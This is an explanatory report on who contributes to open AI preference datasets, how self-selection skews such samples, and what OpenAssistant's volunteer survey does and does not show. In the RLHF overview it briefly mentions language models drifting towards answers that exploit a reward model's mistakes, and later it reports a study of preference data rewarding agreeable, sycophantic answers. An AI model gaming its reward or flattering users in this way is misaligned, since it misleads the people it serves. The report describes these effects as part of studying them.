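# Who contributes to open preference data: volunteers, crowdworkers and how they are recruited

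## What preference data is and how people come to supply it

Preference data are records of people's judgements that one AI answer to a prompt (a question or instruction) is better than another. Each such judgement is called a preference comparison. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on these comparisons so that the models give answers people want. Researchers also use them to rank models and to study what people ask for. Companies keep most of the comparisons they buy private. A smaller number are open to everyone, and the people who supply them range from unpaid enthusiasts to software engineers paid by the hour.

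### From one judgement to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, an open dataset from 2024. A contributor asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is wise to check a recent source. The contributor preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label showing which one the contributor preferred. It doesn't include the contributor's reason, which may have been the correct name, the caution or simply the longer reply.

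Projects collect preferences in different ways. PRISM's contributors scored each answer from 1 to 100. Other projects ask people to pick one answer out of four, or to place their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu and colleagues' survey has the same title) that developers often discard the finer ratings and train only on which answer was preferred.

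A reward model is a model that learns from many comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. To fit those numbers they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, in which r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt:

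P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

The formula has no term for the person who chose, so which answer counts as better depends on who was asked. Suppose ten people compare two answers and seven pick A. The best fit then puts A ahead by ln(7/3), about 0.85. If only four of another ten people pick A from the same two answers, B comes out ahead by about 0.4. In practice, often only one person makes the comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both PRISM and HH-RLHF, the dataset that the AI company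 Anthropic published in 2022.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because otherwise it tends to drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they need the same human choices.

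### What makes a dataset open

An open preference dataset is a collection of preference comparisons or rankings that others may download and use. Open models do not always come with open preference data. In 2023, Meta let anyone download its Llama 2 model but did not release the preference data used to train it. An estimate quoted in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) put Meta's spending on that data at about $8 million.

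Preference datasets vary in how open they are, mostly because of their licences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released the *HelpSteer3-Preference* data under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. The French government's compar:IA service publishes its votes under the state's standard open licence, but users of the data may not train on the answers from proprietary models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Arena, the company that now runs it, writes in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* that it releases "a fraction of the data collected".

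A preference dataset may include no information about the people who supplied it. Readers of HH-RLHF cannot tell which choices came from the same worker. PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment let readers separate each person's choices and also include personal details, so *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) relies on those two datasets.

### Four kinds of contributor

Volunteers on a project's own site work unpaid because they want the project to exist. The standard example is OpenAssistant, which had more than 13,000 volunteers according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

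Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online marketplace. PRISM, a project by Oxford researchers, recruited its crowdworkers on Prolific, where people sign up to take part in studies for money. It ended with 1,500 contributors and 27,172 comparisons.

Contractors have a closer tie to the buyer. A project hires them individually or through a data-labelling company, usually screens them, and pays them by the hour. For Community Alignment, Meta used a data-labelling platform to hire 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons. Their hourly rates ranged from $28 to $90, depending on education and country. Ziems and colleagues mistakenly describe them as 15,000 participants recruited through the polling firm YouGov. Those 15,000 answered a separate survey, which Zhang and colleagues report in the same paper as Community Alignment.

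Finally, some people vote while using a service. A visitor to compar:IA types a prompt, reads two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and may vote for one, after which the site reveals the names. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Voters get free use of about a hundred models, but no money, badge or place in a ranking.

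It is not always clear which of these groups a contributor belongs to. Researchers disagree even about HH-RLHF, whose workers are "crowdworkers" in some accounts and trained contractors in others. compar:IA is harder to classify. Termignon and colleagues call participation entirely voluntary and interpret the votes as spontaneous public engagement. They also report wide use in schools and universities, and expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for digital skills. Pupils who vote because a lesson calls for it are unpaid, but their votes don't seem spontaneous.

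### Where the pool narrows

Potential contributors drop out at several points before a preference dataset is published. These points differ by kind of contributor, and the dataset normally shows only the people who remained.

To contribute, people must first hear of the work and then meet its rules for taking part. compar:IA's organisers publicise it through schools, workshops and public institutions, and they acknowledge that their users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. A study on Prolific can reach only people who have joined Prolific. compar:IA requires only that users tick a consent box, although its interface was available only in French until November 2025. Contractors face stricter requirements, and those who worked on the science questions in HelpSteer3-Preference needed a relevant degree.

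Many people who could contribute preference data do not. By the same date in February 2026, compar:IA had recorded more than 300,000 unique visitors and about 250,000 votes. On these rounded figures, at least one visitor in six never voted, and the real share must be higher because some people vote repeatedly. No one knows whether the visitors who never voted would have voted like the rest.

Paid projects then screen the people they recruit. Meta put Community Alignment's annotators through a training phase and attention tests, and staff audited the explanations they wrote. Some projects also filter the judgements themselves. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five opinions on each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed too much. This removes careless judgements but also careful ones that disagree with the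 rest, and readers cannot tell from the published preference how often that happens.

For *CoVal*, a dataset of rankings and written criteria, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries for OpenAI. Of these, 685 returned for a follow-up study, though some of the others may not have been invited. How long people keep contributing varies far more when nobody sets a quota. About 70% of the votes that LMArena (2025) analysed were the first in their session, while the longest session had 118 votes.

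Finally, some contributors are missing from the data on who took part. PRISM and Community Alignment collected personal details as part of the paid work, so few of these details are missing. OpenAssistant's organisers had to ask their volunteers to fill in a questionnaire, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. compar:IA collects no personal details, so its organisers cannot describe their voters by age, profession or education, or reweight the votes to match the French population.

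### The supply in 2026

The main releases, in order:

- **2020:** OpenAI publishes Summarize from Feedback, in which annotators choose the better of two summaries.
- **April 2022:** Anthropic releases HH-RLHF, with about 169,000 comparisons by paid workers.
- **2022:** Stanford Human Preferences appears, with 385,000 comparisons inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes.
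- **April 2023:** OpenAssistant publishes 161,443 messages with 461,292 quality ratings.
- **July 2023:** LMSYS makes the first Chatbot Arena release, 33,000 conversations with votes.
- **2024:** PRISM links each comparison to a contributor's profile.
- **March 2025:** The chip maker NVIDIA releases HelpSteer3-Preference, with 40,476 samples.
- **July 2025:** Meta publishes Community Alignment, and LMArena releases 140,000 more conversations.
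- **January 2026:** OpenAI releases CoVal.
- **February 2026:** compar:IA, which publishes continuously, passes 250,000 votes.

New open datasets of human preferences have continued to appear, and some are larger than NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which Lambert describes as the largest recent human preference datasets "released for models" as of 2026. Even at five opinions per sample, HelpSteer3-Preference would hold about 202,000 judgements, fewer than Community Alignment or compar:IA. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) has 1.3 million human preference annotations on long answers to questions. Lambert may mean only data that a developer publishes alongside a model it trained, in which case the claim holds up better.

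It is harder to say how much AI feedback has replaced human judgement. Lambert acknowledges that the mix used for the latest commercial models is unknown outside the companies. Open datasets give some idea. Wang and colleagues tabulate nine general-purpose preference datasets released between April 2022 and March 2025. Humans alone judged five, GPT-4 judged two (UltraFeedback and Nectar), and two combine human and AI labels. Lambert adds that many new teams leave out human data altogether because it costs so much to collect.

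Training sets also commonly mix human and model-generated preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 come from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The developers made the rest by having a stronger model write bad answers and a weaker one write good ones. In *RightDiff* (2026), a large Qwen model re-judges public pairs and writes out its reasons, and the researchers discard its output wherever it contradicts the published label. Sometimes researchers replace the human choices but keep the dataset's name. For one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and answers but had GPT-4o pick the winners. They did this to test the effect of the answers on offer, but a reader who saw only "trained on PRISM" would assume that 1,500 people had been consulted.

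Wang and colleagues defend human labels partly by arguing that GPT-4 is a mediocre judge that favours its own style. That argument is out of date because it concerns a model from 2023. They also observe, more convincingly, that in May 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate, even though these companies had the strongest models.

Researchers still use the early datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) relies on HH-RLHF, and *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and Summarize from Feedback. Later collections also reused prompts that HH-RLHF's workers wrote. Because companies keep their own data private, outsiders who want to know what human feedback rewards have little else to examine.

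In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether people prefer answers that agree with them. For prompts containing a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, they took the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won and subtracted the share in which the less agreeable one won. The difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differed in their prompts and instructions, so the variation between them cannot be attributed to the annotators alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues nonetheless count the choice of annotators among the likely causes, and they suggest more representative pools as one remedy.

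## How self-selection turns a recruitment channel into a skewed sample

Whether contributors resemble a wider population depends on how likely each member of that population was to contribute. In a probability sample, everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far off an average is likely to be. Volunteers, crowdworkers and people who vote on a website form an opt-in sample. They chose to join, and nobody knows how likely they were to do so. Survey statisticians faced the same problem when polling moved to the web, and they worked out how it affects an average.

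### The error in an average

Call a person's chance of joining ρ, and let Y be whatever the researcher wants to average. Y can be a number such as age. It can also be 1 for people who prefer longer answers and 0 for people who don't, in which case the average is a share. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives the standard formula for the gap between the joiners' average and the population's:

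error ≈ covariance of ρ and Y / average of ρ

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The derivation is short:

1. In a population of N people, the expected number of joiners is N × (average of ρ).
2. Each joiner brings their own Y, so the expected total of Y in the pool is N × (average of ρ × Y).
3. Dividing the total by the number gives the joiners' average, roughly (average of ρ × Y) / (average of ρ). It is only roughly right because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of two averages.
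4. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves (average of ρ × Y − average of ρ × average of Y) / (average of ρ). The top line is the definition of covariance.

If joining is unrelated to Y, the error is zero, even if the pool is unusual in other ways. The formula doesn't include the number of people who joined.

In an invented population, half the people follow AI news (group A) and half don't (group B). Members of A have a 9% chance of joining a preference project and members of B have a 1% chance, so the average chance is 5%. If ρ is each person's chance of joining, and Y is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, the average of ρ × Y is 0.045. Subtracting the product of their separate averages, 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, gives a covariance of 0.02. Dividing that by the average chance of joining, 0.05, gives an error of 0.40 in A's share, so A is 50% of the population but 90% of the pool.

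Two fairly ordinary differences are enough to produce a ratio as high as nine to one. Suppose the organisers recruit on the chat platform Discord, where their message reaches 30% of A and 10% of B. Of those who see it, 30% in A and 10% in B sign up, so 9% of all A and 1% of all B join. The channel accounts for a factor of three and people's own choice for another three.

If each A then does four times as much work as each B, A supplies 3.6 comparisons for every 0.1 from B, or about 97% of the data. This is A's contribution-weighted share, meaning its share of the data rather than of the people. The same formula gives this share if ρ is the expected number of comparisons per person.

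A lopsided pool distorts the recorded preferences only if the groups disagree. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) extend this point from surveys to data labelling, where it matters who labels when people's characteristics correlate with the labels they give. Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the longer of two answers. The population figure is 55%, but counting each person in the pool once gives 67%, and counting each comparison once gives 69%. Most of the distortion here comes from who joined, and the extra work by A adds only two points because A already dominated the pool.

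People without access to the channel have a ρ of zero. Bethlehem calculates the bias from this lack of coverage separately, by multiplying the share of people left out by the difference between them and everyone else. Wider access shrinks that share but may increase the difference, because the people still without internet access could be increasingly unlike the rest.

The Dutch parliamentary election of 2006 gives some idea of the size of these errors. Three polls of web panels were off by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party, even after the pollsters weighted the answers. A survey of people picked at random from the population register was off by an average of 0.4. Its interviewers also visited people in person, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

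A campaign can also sway an open vote. More than 90,000 people voted online for the Dutch Book of the Year in 2005, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that wasn't on the list of nominees. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had urged their followers to vote for it.

### Why millions of volunteers can be worth a few hundred random people

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the error using the people who actually joined instead of their chances of joining. This makes the equation exact:

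error = r × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that joined, σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population, and r is the correlation between Y and having joined. This is Bethlehem's covariance in another form, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of both variables, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as joining is √(f(1 − f)).

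Random sampling keeps r extremely close to zero in a large population. Self-selection gives no such guarantee. Meng measured the cost by asking how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error:

equivalent random sample ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / r²

Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large online election survey suggested an r of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, responded, f / (1 − f) would be 1/99 and 1 / r² would be 40,000, which multiply to about 400. Those 2.3 million self-reports would estimate Trump's support no better than 400 people chosen at random, provided that all 400 replied.

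In a tied race, a correlation of −0.005 means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump's share of the pool is then 47.5% instead of 50%. The textbook margin of error for 2.3 million people is about 0.06 percentage points, so an analyst who trusted it would be almost certain of a wrong result. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The invented pool, with joining rates of 9% and 1%, is far worse. It estimates A's share of the population about as accurately as a random sample of between one and two people.

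In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) checked surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against official records. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. In April, its estimates were no more accurate than those from a random sample of fewer than ten people. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points in mid-May.

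*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar pattern in India, where an opt-in survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by an average of 37 points, compared with 14 for a designed survey of 2,700. A small sample does not prevent such errors by itself. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys in the United States, and two of them also missed the official figure.

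Meng also proposed a "law of large populations". If r stays the same, the error grows with the square root of the population size, relative to the error of a random sample as large as the pool. Little (2023), in *The "Law of Large Populations" Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift in Survey Sampling*, prefers another form:

error = (1 − f) × (average of those who joined − average of those who didn't)

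This ties the error to the sample and not to the size of the population. Both equations are exact, so the dispute is about which quantity is likely to stay constant from one population to the next. Little's version is more convenient for preference data. The contributors to any open dataset are a tiny fraction of the public, so 1 − f is practically 1 and the error is the difference between contributors and everyone else. Collecting another 100,000 comparisons from the same sort of people would not reduce it.

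A reader cannot use either equation to calculate the error from the dataset alone, because it contains only people who joined. Meng needed election returns, and Bradley and colleagues needed vaccination records, but there is no official count of which AI answers the public prefers.

### Counting contributors by how much they supply

A dataset can also lean heavily on a few individuals, whatever group they belong to. The effective number of contributors measures this:

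effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is one person's share of the comparisons. If 100 people contribute equally, every share is 0.01, the squares add up to 0.01, and the effective number is 100. If one person makes half the comparisons and the other 99 split the rest evenly, the effective number falls to just under 4. Survey statisticians use the same quantity for weighted samples and usually write it as n / (1 + CV²), where n is the number of people and CV is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean.

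The formula treats each person as holding one view that all their comparisons repeat. If that were true, the average over all comparisons would have as much random error as an average over the number of equal contributors the formula gives. People judge different prompts differently, so a prolific contributor adds somewhat more information than the formula implies.

A pool can have a high effective number and still be unbalanced. If 90 members of A make four comparisons each and 10 members of B make one each, the effective number is 94, close to the headcount, but A supplies 97% of the data. The formula also omits selection error, which Meng's equivalent random sample includes. Several thousand people who contribute equally may therefore be only as informative as a random sample of a handful of people.

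### What silence allows

Some projects ask contributors about themselves, but not everyone answers. One way to handle this non-response is to assume nothing about the missing people and calculate the range of possible results. Suppose 600 of a project's 1,000 contributors answer a questionnaire, and 80% of those, or 480 people, are programmers. If none of the other 400 contributors is a programmer, the true share is 48%. If all of them are, it is 88%. The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer, which here is 40 percentage points.

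*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds in 1953 and gave them up because they were so wide. The economist Charles Manski later revived them. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (2024), Dominitz and Manski apply them to an ordinary national poll from the summer of 2024. *The New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named Trump or Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could be anywhere from about 1% to 99% (50.1% ± 49.3%). Interviewing more people at the same response rate would barely narrow this range.

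Assumptions narrow the range, and the method shows how much each one narrows it. If Trump's support among non-respondents lies between 30% and 70%, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If non-respondents are between 0 and 10 points more favourable to Biden than respondents are, the estimate becomes 49.5% ± 5.1%. Readers who doubt either assumption can substitute their own.

For preference data, the bounds are much more useful for describing a project's contributors than for describing the public, because a project knows how many contributors it has and may get replies from a large part of them, but it hears from almost none of the public. The bounds can also be wider for shares of the data than for shares of contributors. If the 400 contributors who didn't reply supplied 70% of the comparisons, the programmers' share of the comparisons is uncertain by 70 points, while their share of contributors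 is uncertain by 40.

### Weighting to census figures

Analysts usually correct a skewed pool by weighting. They sort people into groups whose size the census records, then weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the invented example, each member of A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, and each member of B gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If 70% of the joiners from A and 40% of those from B prefer the longer answer, the weighted figure is 55%, which is correct. If each member of A also does four times as many comparisons as each member of B, each comparison from B needs 36 times the weight of one from A.

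It works here because the members of B who joined have the same preferences as those who didn't. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", meaning that within each group, joining is unrelated to the answer. It is plausible when the groups capture most of what influences both joining and the answer. The invented groups do so by design, but no census records whether people follow AI news. A real analyst would have age, sex and education, and would have to assume that these are adequate proxies for interest in AI.

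Suppose that the few members of B who join are unusually keen on chatbots, and 60% of them prefer the longer answer, compared with 40% of B as a whole. The unweighted figure is then 69% and the weighted figure 65%, but the true figure is still 55%. Weighting has corrected the balance between the groups but not the selection within B. Dominitz and Manski go further, saying that if nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, weighting by background does not narrow the worst-case bounds.

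In late March 2021, only 14% of respondents to the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had no education beyond high school, against 39% of adults. The bureau's weights corrected for education and race, but by mid-May the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence, which the bureau didn't weight for, contributed to the error. They also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos panel using only age and gender, to roughly match the Facebook survey's weights. The panel then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time, so recruitment mattered more than weighting for that outcome.

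Weighting up a nearly absent group makes estimates less precise. If 1,000 people make one comparison each and 100 of them belong to B, weighting B up to half the population cuts the effective number of contributors to 360. If only 10 belong to B, each of them counts as 50 people and the effective number drops to about 40. Analysts often cap these weights, which brings back some of the original error. Weighting cannot correct for B's absence if nobody from B joined.

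A skewed sample is harder to correct in preference datasets than in most opinion polls. Everyone in a poll answers roughly the same questions, but each item in a labelling project usually goes to about three people, or to just one, as in PRISM. Eckman and colleagues observe that machine-learning teams typically don't correct for unrepresentative labellers, partly because three people cannot represent a population. Weights can still rebalance an average across the whole dataset, but they can't show how other people would have judged a prompt that only one labeller saw.

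Eckman and colleagues describe a simulation of one possible remedy, which copies labels from the under-represented group until the mix for each item matches the population. If an item has six labels from one type of person and three from another, the method duplicates the three so that both types count equally. The copied labels still reflect only three people's judgements, and the method needs at least one label from each type on every item.

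## OpenAssistant's volunteers and what their survey shows

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT from conversations that unpaid volunteers wrote, rated and ranked. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) credits more than 13,500 volunteers with the first release. It also reports a survey that 270 volunteers answered. Nearly nine in ten respondents were men, and the median age was 26. Both figures depend on how people found the project and on which volunteers saw the survey.

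### How people heard about the project

The project grew out of two online communities. In an early planning page, *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, OpenAssistant's organisers described themselves as communities around two Discord servers. One belonged to LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for machine learning, and the other to Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos explaining machine-learning research. Programmers who wanted to help could join through either server, or through a third that OpenAssistant ran to coordinate the work.

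Volunteers began writing messages on 16 January 2023. On 5 February the four founders published *We Need Your Help!* (Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues, 2023), which asked the public to help collect data for "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT". Supporters also publicised the project. One of them, a user called coconautico on Reddit's machine-learning forum, presented the work as a question-and-answer game and urged people from other countries and cultures to play. Readers of that forum and most of the audience for Kilcher's videos already followed machine learning.

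The effect of publicity is clearest among Spanish speakers. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large number of Spanish messages to prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community who promoted the project. In OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, which covers the project from January to November 2023, 47,513 of the 208,584 messages (23%) are in Spanish, compared with 41% in English and 5% in Chinese.

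For the smaller languages in the release, the number of messages bears little relation to the number of speakers. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but only 14 messages, while Bavarian has 217 and Esperanto has 1,405. Because these are counts of messages rather than people, one enthusiast could have written much of the Esperanto. The counts still give a better idea of where the project's publicity reached than the survey does, because every message has a language label, while the survey relied on people filling in a form.

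Using only the finished conversations, which the organisers consider sufficient for most training, changes the balance between languages again. These conversations contain about 76% of the English messages but only 59% of the Spanish ones. A model trained on them therefore learns from a more English-speaking group than the full set of volunteers.

Most contributions also came early. The dataset reached 161,443 messages by the first release in April, or more than 50,000 a month. Over the next seven months or so, it grew by 47,141, about 7,000 a month. OpenAssistant celebrated the many YouTube videos about the April release, so a lack of attention doesn't explain the slowdown. Perhaps visitors had less reason to write training data once they could chat with a finished model.

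Kilcher and colleagues charted the growth of the Discord group alongside views of YouTube videos about the project, and concluded that media events influenced the arrival of new contributors. They did not report how many volunteers came through each channel, so it is unclear what share of the 13,500 were Kilcher's viewers, LAION's regulars or people who had only seen a link.

### Tasks, points and leaderboards

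The website split the work into small steps. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, answer as the AI assistant, continue the conversation as the user, label a message for quality or problems, or rank several answers to the same prompt. They could choose a task or let the site pick one. Conversations advanced one message at a time, so someone who did only one task still left something usable. Kilcher and colleagues adopted this design because they expected people to drop out.

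Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, although a small number of them did a large part of the work. So many wanted to write prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts would become conversations. Of the 66,497 conversations in the first release, 52,159 contain only an unanswered prompt. Writing the assistant's replies took longer and often meant looking things up, but many volunteers told the organisers they enjoyed it most.

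The project paid nobody. It awarded points, which counted towards levels and towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The rules encouraged the harder work:

- An assistant's answer earned more points than a prompt.
- A large part of the points arrived later and depended on other volunteers. An answer gained points if others ranked it highly.
- A volunteer could lose points if others marked a message as spam or voted it down.

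The page for writing answers also had a progress bar that filled up as the text got longer. Moderators had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and negative labels so that they could check those users first.

Points like these may affect who stays as well as how much they do. Part of the score depended on other volunteers' approval, so someone whose idea of a good answer differed from the majority's would have earned less and may have lost interest sooner. If so, the pool would have become more uniform over time. This is a guess about OpenAssistant, because Kilcher and colleagues report no comparison of volunteers with and without points. Experimental evidence from Wikipedia suggests that recognition helps keep volunteers. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen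 newcomers, and more of them were still editing over the following year than in the group that got nothing. Those newcomers received their awards by chance, though, whereas people must compete to climb a leaderboard, and that may well put off some of the people an award would please.

### What the respondents said

The organisers announced the survey, a Google Form, on the project's Discord channel. It asked about people's backgrounds, motives and satisfaction with the project. It left out ethnicity and nationality but asked about education, English proficiency, country of origin and the language people mostly contributed in. The form was in English, and the organisers expected to miss people who spoke only Spanish, for example, so they planned translations.

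In the main text, Kilcher and colleagues describe the first 226 answers, which came from 201 men, 10 women, 5 people who chose "non-binary / other" and 10 who preferred not to say. The appendix has results for 270 respondents. The much-quoted figure of 89.1% male doesn't match a whole number of people out of either 226 or 270, so it probably comes from a count in between. The discrepancy is a fraction of a percentage point and doesn't affect the other results.

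In the survey, 111 respondents said OpenAssistant was their first community project. Another 154 had contributed to projects before, 110 to a few and 44 to multiple open-source projects. Five preferred not to say.

Respondents also rated six statements about the project:

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was clear how to contribute | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| I could always ask for help | 59% | 32% | 10% |
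| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| The messages I rated were of really high quality | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Overall, I'm glad I contributed | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The 96% in the last row doesn't measure how a typical volunteer felt, because the announcement mostly reached people who were still active on Discord. Anyone who had tried a few tasks in January and found them dull was unlikely to see it. Even among those who stayed, two in five found the tasks repetitive, and people can be glad they helped without having enjoyed it much.

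### Were the volunteers technical?

Kilcher and colleagues write that the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered their survey differed in education, motivation, understanding and use of AI, and plans for the finished assistant, although the recruitment channels might suggest a group of technical people. Their appendix breaks down familiarity with AI and motives by level of education.

The figures on earlier experience also suggest that most respondents were not seasoned programmers. Only 44 of the 270, or 16%, chose the answer that mentioned multiple open-source projects. The 110 who had contributed to "a few projects" may have meant software, but the question was about community projects of any kind, so they could equally have meant Wikipedia. Another 41% had never contributed to a community project.

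However, variety among the respondents doesn't show that they resembled the public, because the organisers had no comparison group. In early 2023, a daily ChatGPT user and a professional model trainer differed a great deal in their familiarity with AI, but both were much more familiar with it than the average adult. The organisers also don't mention asking about occupation, which would have been the most direct test of whether the respondents were typical.

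The topics of the English messages range from cooking and music to programming and quantum physics. This range is weak evidence about the writers, because the project instructed them in its guidelines to vary their prompts and ask about real-life situations.

On balance, "interested in AI" is a safer description of the volunteers than "technical", because it fits every known recruitment channel and doesn't assume that most of them were engineers. But it leaves out age and experience with chatbots, which may matter more for a preference dataset. A 26-year-old student who likes chatbots and a 26-year-old engineer who builds them may well agree on what a good answer looks like, and both may disagree with a 60-year-old who has never used one.

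### From 270 respondents to "the annotators"

About 13,500 people volunteered, and 270 of them (2%) answered the survey. In their description of the survey, Kilcher and colleagues warn that recruiting through Discord favours people who use it and were active around the time of the announcement, and they say they intend to e-mail registered users. Their limitations section omits this warning and states that 89.1% of "the annotators" identify as male. The Decoder, a news site, went further in its report on the release and wrote that mostly male annotators had contributed the training data.

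Each restatement is a stronger claim than the last. The first is about the people who answered the survey, the second is about everyone who contributed, and the third is about the data. Even with a perfect survey, the third would be wrong if women had written or ranked more per person than men.

The worst-case bounds on the male share of the 13,500 volunteers are about 2% and almost 100%, because only 270 answered the survey. About 241 of those 270 were men. The lower bound assumes that none of the other 13,230 volunteers was a man (241 / 13,500), and the upper bound assumes that all of them were (13,471 / 13,500). Treating the 270 as a random sample would give a margin of error of only 3.7 percentage points either way.

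Nobody believes that 98% of OpenAssistant's volunteers were women. A more useful approach is to ask how much more likely men would have to be to answer than everyone else. The respondents included 8.2 men for every person who was not a man or preferred not to say (89.1 / 10.9). If men were k times as likely to answer, the ratio among all volunteers was 8.2 / k, which gives the following shares:

| Men's likelihood of answering, relative to everyone else | True male share |
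|---|---|
| Half as likely | 94% |
| Equally likely | 89% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 84% |
| Twice as likely | 80% |
| Four times as likely | 67% |
| About eight times as likely | 50% |

A twofold difference in response rates would be easy to miss, since only 2.2% of the men and 1.1% of everyone else would have answered. The two groups could differ that much just because one checked Discord more often. By Meng's formula for the error of a self-selected sample, a correlation of only about 0.03 between being a man and answering is enough to turn a true share of 80% men into an observed 89%.

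An eightfold difference is much harder to believe, and it understates the case against an even split between men and women, because "everyone else" includes people who withheld their gender. The first 226 respondents included 20 men for every woman, so if the volunteers were evenly split, men would have had to be 20 times as likely as women to answer. If all ten people who preferred not to say were women, the factor would still be ten. Most of the volunteers were therefore probably men, but the survey doesn't support a figure as precise as 89.1%. A range of two-thirds to 95% would be a fairer summary.

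The age figure is even less reliable. Half of the 270 respondents were 26 or younger, but those 135 people make up only 1% of the 13,500 volunteers. Without assumptions about the volunteers who didn't respond, the median age of the whole group could be almost anything. It was probably low, because Discord began as a chat service for gamers and its users tend to be young. This also makes Discord a poor place to measure age, since older volunteers who used only the website never saw the announcement.

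The Discord group included people who wrote code, moderated or just followed the project, so some of the 270 respondents may have contributed few messages or rankings, or none. If any contributed none, the survey covers less than 2% of the people who produced the data.

The organisers had registered users' e-mail addresses, so they could have learned far more from fewer answers. If they had picked 300 users at random and followed up until 200 replied, the worst-case bounds would have been about 33 points apart, plus some sampling error, instead of 98.

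### How researchers corrected Wikipedia's survey

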